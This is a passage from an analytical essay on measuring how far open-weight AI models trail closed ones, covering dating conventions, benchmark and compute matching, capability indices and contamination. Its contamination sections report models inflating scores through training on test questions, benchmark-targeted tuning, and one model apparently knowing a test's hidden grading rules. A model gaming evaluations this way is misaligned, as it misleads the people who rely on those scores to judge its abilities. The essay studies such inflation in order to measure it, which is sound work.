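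Two weeks from the launch is around the end of August, but an analyst should label that a planned date until they have a dated record of the upload. News coverage is a poor substitute for that record. On 14 June 2026, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) warned that, despite its headline, the weights of GLM-5.2 weren't on Hugging Face yet.

Hosted access can come before the announcement. TechNode reported that Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was available on two public services under the name Ox Alpha before its release, so people used the model without knowing who made it.

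Delays of eleven or fourteen days add roughly a tenth to a lag of four months. They matter more when the lag is short, since two weeks is almost a quarter of a two-month lag. The delays could also grow if more developers of open models hold back weights for safety testing.

### Models that laboratories keep back

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models, partly because leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, possibly for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a small group of users, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's practice of limiting their most cyber-capable models to registered organisations.

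A lag measured from public release leaves out the time the laboratory had the model before then, which was about seven months for GPT-4. It therefore understates how far outsiders are behind laboratories' internal models.

Models that never reach the public are harder to account for, and they affect the gap in points and the gap in months differently. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6. It falls between GPT-5 Pro (150.2, October 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), and it came out about six months after GPT-5 Pro. Suppose a laboratory had privately finished a model that scored 165 that April. The gap in points between Kimi K2.6 and the best closed model would rise from about 8, measured against the best public one, GPT-5.5 Pro, to more than 13. The gap in months would stay the same, because the private model doesn't change when closed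 models first passed 150. The private model would affect the gap in months only once an open model reached 165, when an analyst who knew only about public models would start the lag too late.

Staged releases also raise the question of who could use the capability at each stage. In their Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of the American closed models to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have the safeguards on. If an open model matches one of those scores, the start date is the day the public got a version that would refuse some of the tested tasks, and the end date may be the first time people outside a small group could get help with those tasks.

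Public dates are still worth using because anyone can check when a model became available. Outsiders have to take a developer's word for when training ended, and developers have an interest in seeming further ahead than their products suggest. Training may also have no clear end. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, but its base model, which it shares with GLM-5.2, was finished by June. Z.ai attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

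Public access also matters to followers because they can then test the model to find out what they have to match. For a follower that relies on distillation, the lag measured from paid or general access is a fairer measure of how quickly it worked.

The start and end dates should mark the same event for both models, either the end of training or release. Suppose the original finishes training on 1 January and is released on 1 June, and the follower finishes on 1 August and is released on 1 October. The lag is four months between releases and seven months between completions. Counting from the original's completion to the follower's release gives nine months. That is a fair measure of how long the capability took to go from one laboratory to the public, but it overstates how far behind the follower's engineers were, because it includes the two months between when they caught up and when they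 released their model.

For most purposes, the best default is to measure the lag from the date the tested version of the original became generally available to the date the follower's weights did. If the original had a limited preview, or its developer has disclosed when training finished, a second figure measured from that earlier date shows how much of the original's lead the first figure leaves out.

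## Matching on benchmark results or on training compute

After choosing which events to date, you have to decide whether to match models on benchmark results or on training compute. That choice can determine whether two models match. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scores higher than the original GPT-4 on the ECI, but DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute.

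### Using one benchmark

The simplest rule is to take one benchmark, note the original's score and wait for the first follower that scores at least as high. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* does this for WeirdML, a test of difficult coding, and finds that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. Such results are easy to understand and anyone can check them, but the rule works only while the test is hard enough to separate good models from very good ones.

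Tests don't stay hard for long. RedMonk (2026) notes that open and closed models alike can now effectively solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. When an original model and its follower both score close to 100%, the follower counts as a match even if the original is much more capable. Epoch AI saw scores on a newer test, about assembling IKEA furniture, rise from 28% to 80% in ten months.

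Very hard tests can't separate weak models. yaroslavvb compares models of all ages on an index of tests that challenge today's models. The older ones all score low, so small differences determine their order. The widest gap on yaroslavvb's chart, 9.8 months, comes from matching DeepSeek-V3 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus of March 2024. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024, so its lag would be several months shorter.

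Each benchmark also covers only a few abilities. Epoch AI lists these scores, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models released one to two months earlier. The first two tests cover mathematics, GPQA Diamond covers science, and Cybench covers hacking.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 10 | 6 | 7 |
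| GPQA Diamond | 51 | 49 | 54 |
| WeirdML | 21 | no score | 31 |
| Cybench | 8 | no score | 18 |

Llama was ahead of both closed models if judged only by OTIS Mock AIME. On Cybench, it scored less than half as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its match on that benchmark would have to be an earlier or weaker closed model.

The lag and its trend still differ by test. In 2026 Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind on the ECI, six to seven on cyber tasks and about seven on furniture assembly. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) gets the date in its title by drawing a straight line through the lag on a single benchmark and extending it to zero. Doubleword doesn't take this date seriously, and repeats the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but other measures gave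 different lags and trends.

The choice of test can also favour one side. The newsletter Interconnects points out that open models were very far behind on a few tests that differ from the ones developers usually train for, including WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Its author presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American laboratories do, though he also considers their models strong. If he is right, well-known benchmarks will give shorter lags than unfamiliar ones, even if no test questions have leaked into the training data.

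You can't compare gaps in points across tests either, because scores on different tests rise at different speeds. In early 2025 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 led Phi-4, the best downloadable model when o1 came out, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and 29 points on MATH Level 5. The 29-point gap could still represent less time than the 20-point gap.

### Epoch AI's report of November 2024

Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* was an early attempt to measure the lag across many models and several tests. Ben Cottier, who had written the GPT-3 case studies, led the work. According to TIME, the researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the best open and closed models on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They separately compared training compute because it had historically been a good proxy for capability.

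Open models were 5 to 22 months behind depending on the task, as *Beyond the Binary* notes. Cottier summed this up as about one year. The report's most prominent example was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. (WeirdML's comparison starts from a version of GPT-4 dated June 2023, which makes the lag to the same Llama model 13 months.)

Matching on training compute gave almost the same lag at that time. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2 a day after Llama 3.1, with weights that people could download for non-commercial use. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as its estimate for GPT-4. The compute lag from GPT-4 to Mistral Large 2 is therefore also about 16 months.

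These figures describe 2024. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, it ranked third of the 67 models Epoch AI tracked, and it has since fallen to 162nd of 240. By October 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag between open and closed models was around three months. That estimate used the ECI instead of separate benchmarks, so the drop from a year to three months partly reflects a change of method.

### How combined scores work

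Averaging several benchmarks covers more abilities, but a plain average is fair only if every model was tested on every benchmark. This rarely happens over several years, because testers drop old benchmarks once models can solve them and seldom run old models on new ones. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into eras, choose benchmarks for each era and normalise the scores within it. CAISI and Epoch AI put all models on one scale, using methods based on item response theory (IRT), which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from the same results.

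In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task depends on one number for the model and one for the task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). The model has a 50% chance of success if its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

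This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose the tasks within each test are equally hard. On an easy test, model A solves 50% of the tasks and model B solves 73%, so B is one unit more able than A. On a harder test, B solves 27% and model C solves 50%, so C is one unit more able than B. C is therefore two units more able than A, and would probably solve about 88% of the easy test. Real results don't fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

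A difference in ability is easiest to understand as a ratio of odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 75% chance has odds of 3. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

odds of model 1 ÷ odds of model 2 = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

CAISI reports abilities in points, and a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. A model with 1260 points is 460 ahead of one with 800, so its odds are 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14 times as high. (CAISI labels its chart with a threefold change for every 200 points, rounded from the square root of ten.) The difference in success rate, in percentage points, depends on how hard the tasks are.

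| Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The gap in ability is the same in all three rows, but the gap in scores almost disappears on a test that is easy for both models. A saturated benchmark therefore makes a follower look closer than it is.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. It uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its result on each question, because question-level results are often unavailable. It also gives every benchmark a slope:

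score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. To go from a score of 27% to 73%, a model has to gain two units of capability if the slope is 1, but only one if the slope is 2. A benchmark that mixes easy and very hard tasks has a low slope, because scores on it rise gradually as capability increases.

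Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since it would share too few benchmarks with the other models. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. They therefore set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI rescales the results to produce the ECI.

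The formula contains no dates, so it does not require capability to rise steadily. Ho and colleagues nevertheless found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 scored 1.60 on their original scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at the frontier's average rate.

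A single number can't describe everything a model does. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A follower can therefore match a Claude model's ECI while trailing it in programming. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation, so it is a good summary with some large exceptions.

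The choice of benchmarks also matters, and theirs probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost twice without adding any information about the models. The difficulty of the newest tests is especially uncertain, because few models have scored well on them. Interconnects objects more generally that an index such as Artificial Analysis's combines too many uncertainties and weaknesses into one number. It therefore makes sense to report the combined lag alongside separate lags for the abilities that matter most to the reader.

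### What matching on compute shows

Matching on compute compares the resources of two developers. To estimate a model's training compute, analysts need the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token, and the number of tokens in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of additions and multiplications per active parameter for each training token. DeepSeek-V2 has 21 billion active parameters and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP.

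For closed models, one or both of these numbers are often missing. The Chinese developer of GLM-4 disclosed that it trained the model on ten trillion tokens but did not disclose the parameter count. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP depends on someone else's unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters. If the true number were 100 billion, the estimate would be double the correct figure. The estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative. Epoch AI's October 2025 table has no figure for o3-mini, and estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 are missing.

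Epoch AI's figures show how much the results of the two matching methods have diverged since 2024. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Follower | Training compute, FLOP | Share of GPT-4's compute | Matches GPT-4's capability? | Matches GPT-4's compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 100% | Yes, at least from its November 2024 version | Yes |
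| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16% | Yes, with an ECI score of 133 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 46% | Yes, since CAISI found it similar to GPT-5 | No |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out more than three years after GPT-4 and is far more capable, but DeepSeek trained it with less than half the compute. It therefore doesn't end the lag behind GPT-4 if a match requires equal compute. If a match instead requires equal capability, Meta had ended the lag by July 2024 and DeepSeek by December 2024.

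Much of the difference comes from better training methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly these reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, whose members share a training recipe, to measure how much extra compute increases capability. They then attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

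At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 in December 2024 with about 4% of GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek-V3 used 16% and scored seven points higher, which is roughly as expected. But the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction in the compute required to a fiftyfold reduction each year. Most of the uncertainty is about how much capability improves with extra compute. That improvement was noticeably smaller in the Llama 3.1 family than in the two earlier families.

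Training compute also leaves out several other ways to improve a model:

- A distilled model benefits from the compute that went into its teacher, but its own total doesn't include it.
- The usual formula counts only pretraining. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 entirely through post-training, so a pretraining estimate would be the same for both.
- A model can do better by spending longer on each answer. In the October 2025 table from Epoch AI, o3-mini scores 138.5 at medium effort and 140.4 at high effort, although its training compute is the same.

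Developers don't always try to get the most capability out of a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI found that recent models train on about 20 times more data per parameter than DeepMind's 2022 research suggested was best. For the same training compute, this makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Two developers could therefore use the same training compute and end up with models of different capability because one cared more about running costs.

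### Turning a compute ratio into months

If the largest training runs grow at a steady rate, you can turn the ratio between two models' compute into a lag:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used nearly seven times as much training compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the training compute of the largest closed models grows fourfold each year, the lag is log(7) ÷ log(4), or about 1.4 years (17 months).

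This answer depends on two uncertain numbers, the estimate of GPT-5's training compute and the growth rate. If the compute estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the lag could be from 11 to 23 months. The growth rate matters even more. According to the same estimates, GPT-5 used a little over three times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 29 months earlier. That is growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which gives a lag of about four years in the formula. The true growth rate could be higher, because GPT-5 may not have been the largest training run of its time, but an analyst has to choose one rate to calculate the lag.

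The formula also gives the time since closed developers last trained at the follower's scale, which isn't the same as how far behind the follower is in capability. CAISI's comparison of the models' capabilities puts V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

The difference makes more sense if you estimate how much capability the extra compute adds. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds the same amount. Their average for the Llama families implies that seven times the compute adds about 0.33 units of capability. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so the extra compute equals about seven months of progress. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate measured on older Llama models to much larger ones. But it helps explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have only fairly small leads in performance despite having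 vastly more resources than open developers, which Interconnects presents as surprising.

### Which basis to use

Matching on benchmark results is the right choice for questions about misuse. If the concern is a single ability, such as hacking, a combined score can hide a model's weakness or strength in that ability. A combined score is usually better than any single benchmark for describing how far open models trail closed ones in general.

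Matching on compute is better for questions about resources, such as whether export controls on chips are limiting the size of a country's training runs. It can also help interpret a short capability lag. A follower that matches the original's capability with much less compute may have found better methods, started later when good methods were already public, or distilled another model. The compute figure doesn't show which of these happened, only that the follower hasn't proved it can train at the original's scale.

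Some analysts match models on running cost or on the hardware they need. In an equal-cost comparison, the follower has to reach the original's score without costing more per task. DeepSeek's R1 meets the cost condition against o1, since an Epoch AI analysis from January 2025 described it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A customer with a small budget might never have been able to afford o1 for a large job, so for that customer R1 was the first model with the capability.

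In August 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of a year or less for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Two months later, it reported an average lag of around three months for open-weight models of any size. Developers therefore seem to have needed up to nine more months to get the same performance from a model small enough to run at home. The shorter lag is relevant to a company with its own servers, and the longer lag is a better guide to when individuals can run the capability on their own machines.

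## Contamination and the difference between public and private tests

A benchmark score is a fair way to match two models only if neither was trained on the questions. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, raises the model's score without making it more capable. If contamination raises an open model's score, that model seems to match a closed one sooner than it did, and the measured lag is too short.

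If the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month, an open model whose score is inflated by 2.5 points would look two months closer to the frontier than it is. If that model appeared to be 5 points, or four months, behind, it would really be six months behind.

Contamination of closed models has the opposite effect, because they then seem to reach each level too early. The error in the lag depends on the difference between the two:

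real lag = measured lag + (follower's inflation − original's inflation) ÷ points the frontier gains per month

If contamination adds 2.5 points to both scores, the errors cancel. If it adds 2.5 points only to the closed model's score, the measured lag is two months too long. So even if an open model was trained on a test's questions, the measured lag is too short only if the closed model gained less from contamination.

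### How models come to know a test

| Route | Do test questions enter the training data? | Does the gain carry over to new questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the test | Yes | Hardly |
| Paraphrases of the test | Yes, reworded | Hardly |
| Synthetic questions modelled on the test | No | In part |
| Repeated tuning against the public score | No | In part |
| Practice on a wide range of similar tasks | No | Mostly |

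Contamination often happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set of 500 programming tasks based on problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects. The fixes to such problems are normally public too. Developers can search their training data for wording that matches a test, but this misses paraphrases, which reveal the answer just as well.

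Evaluators can leak questions too. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an estimate that people testing closed models through web interfaces exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets to the models' developers.

A developer can also optimize for a test without training on its questions. For example, it can train on thousands of questions that another model wrote in the same style, or train many versions of a model and keep whichever scores highest on the public test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this "benchmaxxing" in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, and use "benchleaking" for cases where the test's own questions enter the training data.

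Training on similar tasks is legitimate, and we can distinguish it from leakage by checking whether the gain remains when the questions are changed. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed small models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions and on paraphrases, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. After this subtraction, models trained on the test had an advantage of 18.7 percentage points on the original wording. Two models trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions had none (−1.2 points).

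Contamination can raise a score by a large amount. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model averaged 42.5% on six tests after training on 15,000 clean examples. A version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests averaged 53.3%, or 10.8 points more. On a benchmark where the frontier gains 2 points a month, that difference would hide more than five months of lag. But a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, so a big jump in score is not in itself a sign of cheating.

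*Gaperon* (2025) describes a more deliberate attempt, in which the developers added test questions to the last stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model. The model matched the benchmark scores of state-of-the-art models but didn't greatly exceed them. The developers note that this doesn't imply the other models were trained the same way.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary harder to draw. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, from his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert (2026) describes a market for training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts during training. Leading American laboratories pay huge sums for new environments, and the laboratories following them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He argues that Chinese laboratories can currently keep up on any evaluation that can be made into an environment. Their models may gain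 real skill this way, but only on the kinds of task that evaluators already measure.

### The lag on public and private tests

A private benchmark is a test whose questions are not published, so developers can't easily train on them. If contamination shortens the measured lag of open models, private tests should give longer lags than public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It covers nine public and eight private benchmarks and has about 110 data points, each recording how long an open model took to reach a score a closed model had already reached.

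In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups have no benchmark in common, so the researchers take the agreement between them as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. The results since July 2024 were much the same when they counted only Chinese open models.

The researchers suggest that developers of open models don't fully filter test questions out of their training data, or train models specifically to do well on the tests, or both. They also speculate that the lag on real work is even longer than on private tests, partly because closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

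Contamination could explain the whole difference of about four months only if it raised open models' public scores by roughly 5 ECI points more than closed models'. That is almost twice the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. An effect that large isn't impossible, but the two groups of tests also differ in several other ways that would make the private lag longer.

The public lag may also depend on who reported the scores. Only three of the nine public benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) have scores from a single independent tester who ran every model in the same way. About 70% of the scores for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, come from developers' own reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, every data point relies on a self-reported score for the open model. Developers tend to choose settings that suit their models,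 which could shorten the public lag even if no questions had leaked.

The kind of task may matter as well. Reasoning tests gave the longest lags of any category, but all three were private, so these results don't show whether the privacy or the reasoning caused the lags. Private tests may also be harder or less familiar. Open models could be less adaptable and so do badly on WeirdML's unusual coding problems even if the problems were public.

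Public and private tests also differ in where the models ran. To protect their private questions, WeirdML, METR and FrontierMath send them to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data, and not to the Chinese developers' own services. (METR is a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks a model can complete.) A hosting company's software can have bugs that make an open model perform slightly worse, and testers may not notice.

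Choosing the data points also required judgement, because few benchmarks test every important model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about whether a recorded model was plausibly the first to reach a given score. The researchers overruled some of these decisions, always to include a data point that Claude had rejected, and published the reasons so that others can check them.

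### When closed developers have seen the questions

The study's own notes show that several of its private tests are only partly private.

| Private test | Who runs it | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath and FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for the test and has access to most of the problems |
| ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize Foundation | Closed models' developers receive the questions during testing |
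| FictionLiveBench | fiction.live | The grading method is undocumented |
| WeirdML | Its creator | None noted |
| SimpleBench | AI Explained | None noted |
| METR Time Horizons | METR | None noted |

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath doesn't prove that it trained on the problems. If it did train on them, its models reached some scores earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes open models look further behind than they are. ARC's "semi-private" questions could cause the same distortion. The public can't download them, but ARC Prize has to send them to a closed model through its developer's API, where the developer could see them. Open models usually run on other companies' machines, so their developers don't see the questions.

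Four of the eight private tests therefore have a known weakness that could lengthen the measured lag. The longer lag on private tests is closer to the truth if open models are contaminated on public tests, but the shorter lag on public tests is closer if closed models are contaminated on private tests.

Developers of open models can receive private questions too, if evaluators test a hosted model before its weights are released. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* reports an alleged case. The Chinese company MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June 2026, and Artificial Analysis published test results for it on 4 June, eight days before the weights were released. In October, the newer M3.1 Flash did unexpectedly well on AA-Omniscience, a mostly private test of about 6,000 questions. A commentator known as Binkg then suggested that MiniMax had collected the questions while Artificial Analysis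 was testing M3.

As evidence, Binkg altered a question so that its correct answer changed, and reported that only M3.1 Flash still gave the old answer. But the question was one of the 600 public ones, so the experiment suggests at most that the model had memorised a published question. It doesn't show that MiniMax collected any private ones.

A fairer comparison would use only the six benchmarks in the study that one independent tester ran for every model. Three are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tests). This would remove the self-reported scores and the known exposure of FrontierMath and ARC, but not the differences in hosting and in the kind of task.

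The same problem affects a more recent result. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, with 60% of the weight on tests that have private questions or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. But Artificial Analysis added two tests, revised three and dropped three others, so the new mix of tasks may explain some of the increase. The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot AI hadn't yet released its weights.

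### Checks for contamination

The most direct check for contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see which models score lower on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a new test called GSM1k. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%, and models more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to drop further. Frontier models showed little or no drop.

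The twin has to be as hard as the original. When researchers paraphrased HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models lost about 21 points because the new wording was harder. To measure contamination's effect on the lag, you therefore need to compare the open model's drop with the closed model's. If an open model falls from 55 to 48 on the twin and a closed model falls from 60 to 57, the twin may be harder for both models, so only the extra 4 points suggest that contamination helped the open model more. If the frontier gains 2 points a month on that test, those 4 points correspond to two months of lag.

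Xiao and Cheng used paraphrases to check 47 public models on four older benchmarks. The rankings on the original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They concluded that contamination mostly raises all scores together. The largest exception was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which had a 16.4-point advantage on GSM8K's original wording.

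That is reassuring for rankings but less so for lags, since a few points can add months to a lag without changing any model's rank. All 47 models also had open weights, and most are now more than two years old, so the result can't show whether today's open models are more contaminated than closed ones. Paraphrased questions also don't expose a model that trained on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng detected such models only with newly generated questions.

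You can also use questions written after a model finished training. Xiao and Cheng found that the reverse, comparing models from before and after an existing benchmark came out, rarely works. In one set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be uncontaminated. In a larger set of 69, the few uncontaminated models were old and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the questions. They got a stable result only for a benchmark from the middle of the period, which had models of similar ability before and after it.

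*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tests twenty models on questions about annual reports. The questions' creator kept them off the web until publication. The researchers warn that such a test may be partly contaminated within a few months, so they also compared models with different training cut-off dates.

A held-out set avoids this if its owner never publishes it. CAISI, for example, includes unpublished tests in its comparisons. SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, has both a public set and 276 tasks from 18 companies' private code. According to Scale AI's June 2026 results, as copied by Wombatech, Meta's Muse Spark scored 55.0% on the public set and 44.7% on the private one. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 51.9% to 47.1%, so it scored higher than Muse Spark on the private set. Both are closed models, so such drops aren't limited to open ones. But each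 private score has a margin of error of about six points, and the private code may be harder to work with.

### Looking for memorised questions

Open weights allow a more revealing check. Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which had not yet been through post-training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced several programming problems from HumanEval in order, along with the original's misspelling of "example".

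The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the entire question and its reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
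| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash dropped from first place to last. The adjusted average is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. For example, ERNIE-5.5-Flash's HumanEval score fell from 100 to under 4, which surely understates its programming ability. The check can also miss contamination, since a model may have trained on a question without reproducing it word for word.

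The results differ too much between developers for a single correction to work for all open models. A lag that ends with ERNIE-5.5-Flash would need a much larger correction than one that ends with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Whether open models are more contaminated than closed ones

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) argues that open-weight models are more prone to accidental exposure because many people modify, merge and redistribute them. This is a good reason to distrust the scores of modified copies, but it matters less for the lag between open and closed models, because analysts usually measure that lag up to the developer's own release.

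DeepSWE, a programming test from the company Datacurve, consists of 113 tasks that Epoch AI describes as written from scratch to limit contamination. It seemed to show a large difference between GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that they scored 70% and 24%, respectively. But Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, scored zero. VentureBeat took this as a sign that easier, possibly contaminated tests had inflated some mid-tier models' scores. The same pattern could appear if long tasks are too hard for smaller models.

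By November, DeepSWE itself showed signs of contamination. Qin and colleagues tested two newer models on 89 of its tasks and on versions of those tasks with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The researchers tested no closed models, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to open ones.

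They also found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro knew the hidden grading rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line. When they asked it to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, it gave the four vocal ranges that the grader checks, although the task doesn't mention them. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so this example is weak evidence on its own. The comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence. An automatic judge found unstated rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, but in Kimi K3's work on only 1. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the new Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro is the highest-scoring open model.

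These results make it likely that some open models' public scores are too high, but they don't show how much more inflated those scores are than closed models' scores. Measuring that difference would require a twin test, run under the same conditions on the leading open and closed models of the same period. Without one, it is better to report the public and private lags separately, and to say which developers may have seen the private questions, than to add a fixed number of months for contamination.

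## Selected evaluations and unequal test conditions

Even if no model has trained on the test questions, a lag estimate can be wrong because someone chose the tests after seeing the results. Suppose an open model is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months behind on five tests, an average of 6 months. The average falls to 4 months if its developer publishes only the three best results and rises to 8 months if a critic publishes only the three worst, although every published score is accurate.

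*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selecting datasets can make a bad method look good. The researchers devised a deliberately bad method for comparing two series of measurements, which discarded the first quarter of each and compared the rest. They then picked 20 datasets on which it beat the ordinary method every time. Results on the full collection showed that the method was useless, but a reader who saw only the 20 couldn't have known. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that selection can still distort results as the number of reported datasets grows.

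If evaluators name the tests before they have any results, the results can't influence the choice. The list may still be unrepresentative, because someone who knows that open models are weak at hacking can name five hacking tests in advance.

A developer may omit a score without trying to hide anything. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the best models now score too high to be told apart. They may have dropped the tests for that reason, or because of cost or marketing.

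### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

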